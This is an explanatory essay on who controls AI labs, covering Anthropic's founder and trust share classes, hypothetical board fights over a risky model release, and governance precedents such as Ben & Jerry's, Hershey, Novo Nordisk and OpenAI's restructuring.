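Anthropic gave its founders much more formal power before its shares went on sale in November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for them. That class became the single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Without it, the founders would have had little say as stockholders. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

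The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company, and most of them have to agree on how to use it. If they cannot, Lichtenberg explains, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. For example, if Class A holders vote 60–40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60–40, and the proposal passes.

Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, but the share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Control could become more concentrated before then. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, whereas a majority of seven founders requires four.

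The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so it can outlast the founders' share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, says the board will at that point divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms will slow anyone trying to take over the company by replacing its directors.

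Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has almost no votes, so they cannot use it to vote against the trust. A partner may still have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Class N stock turns into Class A stock if a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says employees can vote their Class E stock only on limited matters, which it describes as specified protections. Employees do not decide who sits on the board, because the trust and the founders can together elect every director.

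| Decision | Who makes it | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing four directors | The trustees | A change to the trust |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | A split among the founders, which leaves the decision to Class A holders |
| Choosing new trustees | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive | A change to the trust |
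| Running the company and setting its strategy | Executives, under the board's supervision | A majority of the directors |
| Changing the trust without its consent | The founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Either group's refusal |

### What it takes to change or end the trust

Accounts of the failsafe seem to conflict because they describe different documents. The 85% figure comes from an older charter. In the version Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust. That version allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Neither account covers the rules that took effect with the listing, which introduced the Class E and Class F shares.

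Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust in the listed company. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. These accounts are compatible, but neither gives the majority that each group needs, so the exact threshold is uncertain and the old 85% figure may no longer apply.

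With the employees' support, the founders may not need to persuade any outside investors in order to end the trust. If ending it still took 85% of the general votes, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 points. Class A stock carries 49.9% in total, so the holders of about 70% of it would have to side with the founders, and much of it belongs to outside investors.

Outside investors probably can't end the trust without the founders, who can outvote them on any general matter. In 2023 the trust's lawyers described the failsafe as protecting stockholders against the trustees, but by 2026 it mainly protected the founders and their staff.

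Whether this makes the trust weaker depends on the employees. They know more about Anthropic's models than most outsiders, and many joined because they cared about safety. A founder who wanted to abolish the trust for money might fail to persuade them. But employees with a financial stake would also gain from releasing a profitable model, and they work for the founders.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board within three days, although their letter had no legal force. At Anthropic, a similar revolt with the founders' support could become a valid vote to change the trust. The founders cannot change the trust this way on their own, so it is still some evidence of their beliefs. But employees are less independent than an outside body would be, so their consent is a weaker safeguard.

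Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The only remaining constraint on directors would then be the loose duties of a public benefit corporation.

### If the trust's directors want to stop a profitable release

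If Anthropic had a model that would earn $10 billion a year, and the directors appointed by the trust thought it was too dangerous to release, the trustees could not order the company to stop. Popular AI notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, so the four directors would have to act for them.

If all four seats are full and the four directors agree, they can outvote the other three. The board can then tell the executives to withhold the model, and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. The founders cannot use their 50.1% of the general votes to prevent this, because only the trustees can remove those four directors.

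If the other three directors all favour release, a single defection among the trust's four directors would defeat the halt. If each of the four independently has a 90% chance of supporting the halt, the chance that all of them do is only 66%. At 80% each, it falls to 41%. The trustees could replace a director who seemed likely to defect, but only if they learned of the disagreement in time.

An empty seat would be worse, because with three votes on each side, the tie-breaking rule in the September charter would let the chief executive decide, if that rule survived the listing. The four directors might also never get to vote. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on releases.

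If the halt succeeded, the founders could still ask employees to vote with them to change the trust, and then replace the directors. This would probably take long enough for the board to have the model tested again. But if the founders persisted and had the employees' support, they would eventually win, and might only need to threaten a vote. The trust's directors are in a much stronger position if the employees also think the model is dangerous.

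### If the founders oppose the trust's nominee

If the trustees wanted to give one of their seats to a researcher who had publicly called Anthropic reckless, they could do so even if all seven founders objected. Only the Class T share counts in this election, so the founders have no votes. They could still block the choice if the unpublished voting agreement restricted the trust, or if employees helped them change it.

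For the other three seats, by contrast, the founders could elect a candidate by 50.1% to 49.9% even if the trustees and every outside investor were opposed.

Founders can also influence the choice of candidates before anyone votes. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires an independent committee to handle nominations and governance. According to KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trust's power has therefore made it easier for a founder to help choose directors. She cannot cast the trustees' votes, but they may find it awkward to oppose her for years.

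### What the trust has done so far

The trust's clearest influence has been on the board. Two of its appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, so they were well placed to raise concerns about a model. The trust's appointees have mostly been senior business executives, whom a founder with no fear of AI might also have chosen.

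The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, whose release the company restricted in April 2026. If so, executives consulted them on an important decision, but the company might well have restricted the model without their advice. It had held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before the trust could elect any directors.

A decision that the trustees forced through against the executives' opposition would be much better evidence of power. None of these accounts describes one, or a case in which the trust removed a director. Executives may avoid proposing things that the trust's directors would reject, in which case the trust works without visible conflict. Or perhaps nobody has yet asked the trust to approve or prevent anything on which it disagreed with the founders.

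The trustees' backgrounds suggest they are better prepared to judge people and institutions than AI models. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation, was still there in October 2026. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's arrival that month. The fifth place was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

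That may be less of a problem than it sounds. Bernanke has run a central bank, an institution that governments create to resist their own short-term wishes. When Anthropic announced his appointment, he said that AI's effects would depend partly "on the institutions we build around it". Trustees like him may be good at choosing independent directors, but if they have to judge a particular model, they will need technical advice from people who do not report to the founders.

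### Whom does the founders' share protect?

Supporters of the Class F share can argue that it protects Anthropic's mission from investors. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the share, holders of Class A stock could have chosen the three directors the trust does not choose, and a bare majority could have approved ending Anthropic's PBC status if the board proposed it. Contracts with an owner do not always protect a mission. In 2022, for example, Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent directors (Fortune, 2026). The Class F share makes it much harder for investors to gain that kind of control.

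The share also does not affect the trust's four seats, and it expires once most of the founders have left. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust as much as possible could have asked for more. But the founders give up little by agreeing to lose their power after they leave.

The opposing argument is that the founders could have given the 50.1% of votes to the trust rather than to themselves. This would have protected the mission from investors just as well, but the founders would have depended on the trustees for every board seat. They chose instead to elect three directors themselves and to be able, with the employees, to overrule the trust. This choice is defensible because nobody could correct trustees with complete control if they made serious mistakes. But it is also what one would expect from founders who trusted their own judgement more than the trustees'.

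Both descriptions are partly right, but the share protects the founders more fully from investors than from the trust. The founders can defeat investors on any general matter without help. They need the employees' support to defeat the trust, and until they get it, the trust's directors keep their majority.

The Class F share is weak evidence that Anthropic's founders fear AI. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders of companies with no connection to catastrophic risk evidently like to keep control too. The trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's structure, and the Class F share should not count as further evidence of that fear.

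### What the founders have promised to give away

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $20 billion, so each founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The seven pledges total about $112 billion.

The pledge would cost the founders their own money, whereas a cap on returns costs investors. It also reduces the founders' personal temptation to take risks. If releasing a dangerous model raised the share price by $10, a founder with 240 million shares would gain $2.4 billion. A founder who kept only 20% of those shares would still gain $480 million, and might also want a higher price for the donated shares in order to give more to good causes.

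The founders will keep control after giving the stock away, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however little other stock its holders own. The seven founders would then own about 2% of the company between them and could still elect three of its directors.

Anthropic has separately set aside about 5% of the company for a Public Benefit Fund, in the form of 846.8 million Class N shares worth about $70 billion at the offering price. All stockholders bear the cost in proportion to what they own, so the gift is weaker evidence of the founders' own willingness to pay. Class N shares carry almost no votes, so the fund gives nobody a new way to restrain the founders.

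The pledge is good evidence that the founders want to give money away. It is weaker evidence that they fear an AI catastrophe, since a generous founder who thought AI was safe might make the same pledge. It also doesn't change who has power over Anthropic's models.

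## What happened to mission-controlled companies outside AI?

Mission-controlled companies existed long before AI labs, so their history may show how much mission control usually loosens when nobody fears a catastrophe. Many have lasted for generations, but most of these either have no outside investors or have a mission that depends on the company making money. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is the best-documented of the very few that have combined outside investors with a mission that can cost those investors a lot.

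### The bargain between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They promoted progressive causes through the business, and a special class of shares kept them in control after they sold stock to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. In April 2000 the consumer goods multinational Unilever announced an offer that valued the company at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The founders said they would have preferred the company to stay independent.

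To win the deal, Unilever accepted a board it could not control. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only by one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept responsibility for finances and operations. The independent directors were responsible for the social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways they reasonably thought would damage its integrity. According to Food Online (2000), two directors could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

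DeepMind's founders wanted a similar arrangement from Google in 2014, so Ben & Jerry's is a rough guide to what might have happened if Google had given them an independent board with real powers.

For two decades, Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private. In a complaint they later filed against Unilever, the directors said the company dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected. The board may therefore have changed at least one expensive business decision.

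### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. In July 2021, despite Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied West Bank was inconsistent with its values and that Zinger's licence would end the following year. Israeli law did not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's could leave the West Bank only by leaving Israel altogether.

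The chief executive, a Unilever appointee with authority over the company's website, added a line to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors, who had authority over the company's values, told NBC that this was not their position.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Nobody knows how much of that fall came from the dispute, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Fried and Reiter mention that its chief executive, Alan Jope, later announced his retirement, but the Reuters headline they cite links his departure to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor.

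In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, who could then sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names throughout Israel and the West Bank. Unilever argued that it had the right to make the sale because it was responsible for financial and operational decisions. The independent directors sued, claiming that the sale broke the 2000 merger agreement, as Van Voris (2022) reported. The court refused their request for an injunction to stop the sale.

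The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that the rejection was reasonable. The directors sued again that November, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking their public statements about the war in Gaza.

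### How the owner removed the guardians

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Six of the eight directors had left by early 2026, and the two who stayed were company appointees.

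The 2000 agreement let only the independent directors remove one another. Magnum got around this by changing who could serve, and the courts have not yet decided whether it had the right to. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, but he let them challenge the new eligibility rules.

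Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they restored the governance that the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The foundation lost its funding in 2025 and plans to suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it wins its own legal challenge (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026).

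Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusing colleagues, putting friends on the board and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the accusations a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has ruled on them, but they raise a general problem, since nobody else has a routine way to correct a board that chooses its own members.

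The structure worked for 21 years without public conflict, but within five years of the first one, Magnum's changes had left it with no independent directors. A company's early record under a mission guardian may therefore be a poor predictor of how the guardian will fare in a costly dispute.

### Can guardians do too much?

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares all press for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for producing it, and guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. They may therefore take reckless action that both harms investors and sets back the mission, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

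They find it at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors tried to end sales but Zinger got the right to continue them indefinitely. They also find it in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, after which Altman returned and several safety-minded researchers left. They conclude that investors need a way to remove guardians, such as Anthropic's failsafe, and predict that few companies will adopt guardians without one.

The argument is right that guardians who use their strongest power too early, on a weak case, may lose their seats to more compliant people, leaving nobody to act on a strong case later. Even guardians who care only about safety therefore have a reason to be patient.

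But Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose missions can sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three have had crises, but this is weak evidence of a high failure rate. Even if each company had only a 30% chance of a crisis, two or more of the three would have one about 22% of the time. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check the paper's harsher judgements against the facts it reports, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

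One of those judgements is that the Ben & Jerry's directors went beyond the company's historical mission, which Fried and Reiter describe as mainly environmental and charitable. Yet the mission statement they quote also promises to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities", so the directors had an argument for what they did. The outcome was also not quite the opposite of what the directors wanted, since Zinger did not receive the English trademarks and they won promises of money for Palestinian farmers and human rights groups.

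The claim about OpenAI is harder to test because nobody knows how safe the company would have been if the board had not fired Altman. In a shorter version of their argument, Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well have been rendered less safe", and that they do not know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians. Their case is strongest as advice to investors, since a guardian that never costs investors anything gives the public little protection.

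Some people who lived through OpenAI's crisis seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Sutskever and Murati both left to start AI companies, and neither adopted mission guardians (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), though they may fear AI as much as ever.

### Foundations that need their companies to make money

Supporters of mission control often point to Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Both have public shareholders, and a charity has controlled each for decades. Fried and Reiter argue that these companies are poor models for OpenAI because their charities want much the same thing as other shareholders.

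The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in Hershey and uses its income to support a school. Its trustees must keep funding the school, so they have no reason to make Hershey sell less chocolate. The OpenAI Foundation also gains when its company grows, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable product.

Even so, the Hershey trustees have disagreed with public officials. In 2002 they tried to sell the company to make the school's wealth less dependent on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court because he feared the effect on the local community, and a judge temporarily blocked the sale. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that news of the planned sale had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25%, after adjusting for market movements, and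 that its cancellation lowered the price by about 12%.

In the Hershey case, state officials stopped a charity from giving up control of a company more than 20 years before the attorneys general of California and Delaware did something similar at OpenAI. The case also shows that an outside enforcer may have its own aims, since the attorney general was defending a town, while the trust's purpose was to support a school.

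The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the drug company. Its purposes include giving the business a stable basis and funding medical research, for which it needs the company's dividends. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the obesity drug market, the company's chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave because they could not agree with the Foundation on how much to change the board. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chair too.

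The Foundation replaced much of a board within weeks, and employees did not threaten to leave for a competitor as OpenAI's employees had. It had enough votes to win, and employees and investors had less reason to resist because it was trying to improve the business. A guardian that can replace directors to raise profits may still fail when it tries to give them up.

In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2025) make a related distinction between companies that a nonprofit controls for income and those it controls for a social purpose, which they think admirers of nonprofit control often overlook. They also argue that the law should put less weight on whether a controlling nonprofit is independent of its founders and more on whether it is independent of investors in the business.

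### Companies without outside investors

Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes. A separate trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest. In 2022, the founding family of the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the other shares to a nonprofit. Anthropic's trust has the same legal form as Patagonia's, but Anthropic also has investors who expect a return.

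Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, belongs to a nonprofit foundation. It has long earned most of its revenue from a deal that makes Google the browser's default search engine. A company without shareholders can still depend on one commercial partner, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power in 2023.

| Company | Who controls it | Outside investors? | How far the mission conflicts with profit | What happened |
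|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Its owner, with an independent board for mission and brand | Yes, through the parent company | Sharply, on some political questions | 21 years without open conflict, then the loss of all the independent directors |
| Hershey | A trust that funds a school | Yes | Little | The state blocked a sale in 2002, and the trust still has control |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that supports the business and medical research | Yes | Little | The foundation overhauled the board in 2025 |
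| Bosch | A trust, with a foundation as main owner | No | Investors cannot object | Still under the trust's control |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust | No | Investors cannot object | In place only since 2022 |
| Mozilla | A nonprofit foundation | No | Investors cannot object | Still nonprofit-owned, but reliant on Google's money |

Leading AI labs can't easily copy Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla, which have no investors. Bosch and Patagonia were already successful businesses when their owners gave them away, but an AI lab needs billions of dollars before anyone knows whether it will make a profit. Mozilla needed far less computing power than a lab does.

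### What research on foundation ownership can show

A *foundation-owned company* is a business controlled by a foundation or trust instead of by investors or a family. Denmark has many of them, including the brewer Carlsberg, so it is a good place to compare them with other companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Thomsen's earlier comparisons of large Danish companies found that foundation ownership did not make them noticeably less profitable.

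These results are surprising because nobody at a foundation can keep the profits from good management. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund explain the results by arguing that employees who believe in an organization's purpose work hard without needing shares. In a 2025 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, they add that performance pay and shareholder control may weaken this motivation. If so, OpenAI may have weakened its mission when it gave employees a financial stake.

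Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that they tended to perform better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's board. OpenAI's two boards, by contrast, largely overlap. But the study measured financial performance, not how well a foundation protects a mission that costs money.

The survival results also have a selection problem, because founders usually transfer a company to a foundation when it is already doing well. Suppose healthy companies have a 50% chance of lasting another 40 years and fragile ones have a 10% chance, whoever owns them. If 90% of foundation-owned companies start out healthy, 46% of them will survive. If only 30% of other companies start out healthy, 22% will survive. Foundation ownership would then seem to double a company's chance of survival even though it had no effect. Researchers can compare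 companies of similar age, size and industry, but they cannot easily measure everything a founder knew before choosing a foundation.

A company can also survive while its mission changes. *Mission drift* is an organisation's gradual movement away from its stated purpose, usually towards revenue. A brewery that has belonged to a foundation for a century counts as a survivor in these studies whether or not it still does what its founder intended. The studies therefore cannot show how often mission drift happens, which is what an observer of AI labs most needs to know.

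### What the record predicts for an AI lab

Unlike Hershey and Bosch, an AI lab such as Anthropic has a costly mission and a heavy need for outside capital. The closest precedent is Ben & Jerry's, which needed very little capital by comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round, about 92 times what Unilever offered for all of Ben & Jerry's. On this record, such a lab's guardian might work well for years while its decisions cost the company little, but it would face a serious challenge the first time it tried to stop something very profitable. Whoever controlled the money, the staff or the rules for choosing guardians would then have a good chance of winning.

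Unilever's investors had no reason to share the views of Ben & Jerry's directors on the West Bank, but investors in an AI lab would suffer in a catastrophe too, so they have some reason to support directors who try to prevent one. Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders would strongly oppose its guardians if humanity were really at risk. That is plausible when the evidence of danger is clear, but less reassuring when a model has perhaps a 2% chance of causing a disaster and is almost certain to earn billions.

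The Ben & Jerry's case also shows that a structure can collapse without any change in its founders' beliefs. The founders still supported the independent directors, but a new owner had the power to change the rules. Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025 after 47 years with the company. In June 2026 Cohen accused Magnum of being in the "process of destroying" the brand's future (*Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, The Straits Times, 2026).

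If commercial pressure often loosens such limits, loosening at an AI lab is weaker evidence that its leaders have come to fear AI less. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's leaders have become less afraid, and that 90% of leaders who had become less afraid would loosen the lab's limits. If only 10% of leaders whose fears had not changed would do the same, the observer's estimate should rise from 30% to 79% after the limits are loosened. But if 70% of them would do it because they needed capital, the estimate should rise only to 36%. These percentages are invented, and three companies are too few to show whether 10% or 70% is closer to the truth, but the experience of Ben & Jerry's makes 10% hard to defend.

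## What reasons have founders given for loosening the limits?

OpenAI's leaders proposed most of the changes to its limits themselves and explained them in public, whereas Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield objected when a new owner weakened the independent board at Ben & Jerry's. Like OpenAI's leaders, Hassabis and Anthropic have given reasons for relying less on outside oversight or more on founders. Elon Musk has given no known reason for removing xAI's public purpose.

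Four questions help to test a stated reason:

- Could the founder have foreseen the problem when adopting the limit?
- Did the change go further than the reason required?
- Did the founder gain personally?
- Did the founder look for a substitute, such as a binding law?

A reason can be sound even if the answer to one question counts against it. For example, founders who gain from a change may still be right that it was necessary.

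### Earlier and later statements

Latsonas compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone about veganism for years, then orders a steak and says he has reconsidered. The friend may have good reasons, but he owes more of an explanation than someone who never objected to meat. OpenAI and Hassabis are in a similar position on several points.

| Subject | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
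| Shareholders' interests | Altman, 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders" | OpenAI, December 2024: its board should be able to consider its funders' interests directly |
| Capped returns | OpenAI, March 2019: the excess should go to the nonprofit, so that most of the value benefits everyone | Altman, May 2025: the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" |
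| The nonprofit board's power to dismiss Altman | Altman, June 2023: "I think that's important" | OpenAI, December 2024: a plan that would have ended this power |
| Outside oversight of DeepMind | Hassabis, 2014 to 2021: sought a board with outside members | Hassabis, by 2026: safety "isn't about governance structures" |

Altman's 2017 remark is the hardest to reconcile with what followed, because he and the other founders privately agreed that year that they needed a for-profit company. OpenAI made a more flexible statement in 2019, saying it hoped the capped-profit structure would last until it had completed its mission, but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Removing the cap therefore broke no explicit promise to keep it. But OpenAI also said it was "legally and personally" committed to the mission, and critics can reply that this commitment meant little without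 the cap and the nonprofit's control.

### "We need more capital"

OpenAI has cited the need to raise more money for every major change, most convincingly for the first, in 2019. Altman testified in May 2026 that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, and that Musk had stopped giving $5 million a quarter, according to The Mendocino Voice. At Musk's rate, it would have taken 500 years to raise the $10 billion that OpenAI then expected to need. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the court a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough.

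The founders had some excuse for not seeing this in 2015, when they thought progress depended mainly on the ideas of top researchers and less on supercomputers. Others in the field already knew how much computing power mattered. When Musk tried to buy DeepMind, Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power, as Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. But the 2019 change was fairly restrained, since the nonprofit kept control and investors accepted caps on their returns.

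The need for capital is a weaker reason for the later changes. In October 2019 Altman predicted that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*). For comparison, the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion a year. Altman foresaw the need for capital but not its size. By May 2025 he was writing of hundreds of billions of dollars, at least twenty times the 2019 estimate, and possibly trillions.

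Even an unforeseen need on that scale did not require OpenAI to end the nonprofit's control, which it proposed doing in December 2024. Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that the charity in that proposal would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI's investors stayed when it dropped the proposal. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, including $30 billion that February, when outside trustees already had the right to choose most of its directors. OpenAI could not have known this in 2024, and Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, so the comparison is not evidence about the cap. But it suggests that investors will put very large sums into a company whose board they do not choose.

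Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar point to the jury, saying that a museum can open a gift shop, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos" (The Next Web). In other words, a nonprofit may need a business to fund its work, but that does not entitle the business to what the nonprofit was set up to protect.

The need for capital also put OpenAI under commercial pressure sooner than it had planned. In March 2019 it said it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe AGI. OpenAI later wrote that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more money, so it built its first product. The caps limited investors' eventual returns but did not let the company put off earning revenue.

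### "Investors want simpler shares"

OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had negotiated a separate cap with each investor, so later investors had to work out when earlier ones would reach their caps before they could value their own stakes.

A low cap can also make a risky investment unattractive. Suppose a $10 billion stake in an AI company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $200 billion and will otherwise be worthless. Without a cap, the stake is worth $20 billion on average, so an investor would buy it. If the cap is five times the investment, the investor can receive at most $50 billion, so the stake is worth only $5 billion on average and the investor would refuse.

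But a cap of fifteen times the investment would solve this problem. The stake would be worth $15 billion on average, so the investor would buy it, and the nonprofit would receive $50 billion if the company succeeded. OpenAI could have raised the cap and made it the same for everybody instead of abolishing caps. Existing investors might have resisted, and some new ones might have preferred a rival with no cap. OpenAI does not discuss this option in its public explanations.

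The caps on returns did not deter Microsoft, which committed $13 billion to OpenAI under the capped structure. That is small compared with what OpenAI now needs, but more than OpenAI's 2019 estimate of its total needs. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the investment, about seven times the money, according to a memo described in JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. The 2025 restructuring removed Microsoft's caps.

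Founders and employees with shares gained from the change in the same way as investors. Molo told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had "enriched themselves". Altman, however, had repeatedly said that he held no equity. He stood to gain more from the proposal to end the nonprofit's control, which was unrelated to simplifying the shares.

### "There are now many AGI companies"

In a letter of May 2025, Altman gave a reason specific to the cap, that OpenAI no longer looked like the only serious attempt at AGI. He did not explain the connection. Perhaps he meant that competition would keep down any one company's profits, so nobody needed a rule for sharing an enormous surplus. But the caps cost investors almost nothing unless they expected to exceed them, so otherwise OpenAI had little reason to remove them. If investors did expect that, there would still be an enormous surplus to share.

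A better defence is that investors can choose between labs. If two companies look equally promising, investors will prefer the one without a cap, even if they have only a small chance of reaching the cap. The capped company can lower its share price, but then it raises less money per share. A limit that only one company adopts therefore costs that company more as it gains rivals.

OpenAI could have foreseen this drawback. In 2015 Altman wanted to get ahead of Google. In December 2018 Musk emailed OpenAI that, without a complete overhaul, it had no chance of mattering against competitors such as DeepMind, according to Altman's testimony, reported in Quartz (2026). When OpenAI introduced the cap three months later, it promised that it would be willing to merge with another organisation to avoid "a competitive race which would make it hard to prioritize safety". OpenAI therefore treated competition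 as a reason for restraint in 2019, but in 2025 Altman used it to justify removing one.

He could argue that a lab that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. In that case, he needed a substitute that would also apply to competitors, but the letter did not propose one. It listed OpenAI's safety research, its practice of attacking its own models to find weaknesses, and its published rules for how they should behave. OpenAI can change all of these without anyone else's consent.

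The same letter named Anthropic and xAI as labs that had made the public benefit corporation standard. xAI had dropped its public benefit status a year earlier, although this was not yet widely known. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, but its trust already had the right to choose most of the board.

### "The old board did not work"

Neither OpenAI's December 2024 post nor Altman's letter mentions the failed dismissal of November 2023, though OpenAI might have been expected to cite the board's conduct as a reason for restructuring. The post's history of the company goes straight from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to new models in 2024. OpenAI did complain that its board could not directly weigh the interests of its funders, but this was an objection to the board's purpose, not the directors' performance.

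Altman criticised the old directors more openly in court. He said they gave him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, and that he watched years of his work "about to be destroyed". A supporter of the restructuring could argue from this that the old structure let a few people with no money at stake, whom nobody outside the board could replace, nearly end a company with hundreds of employees after a hasty process. On this view, changing the directors might not prevent the next mistake, because the structure would still allow it.

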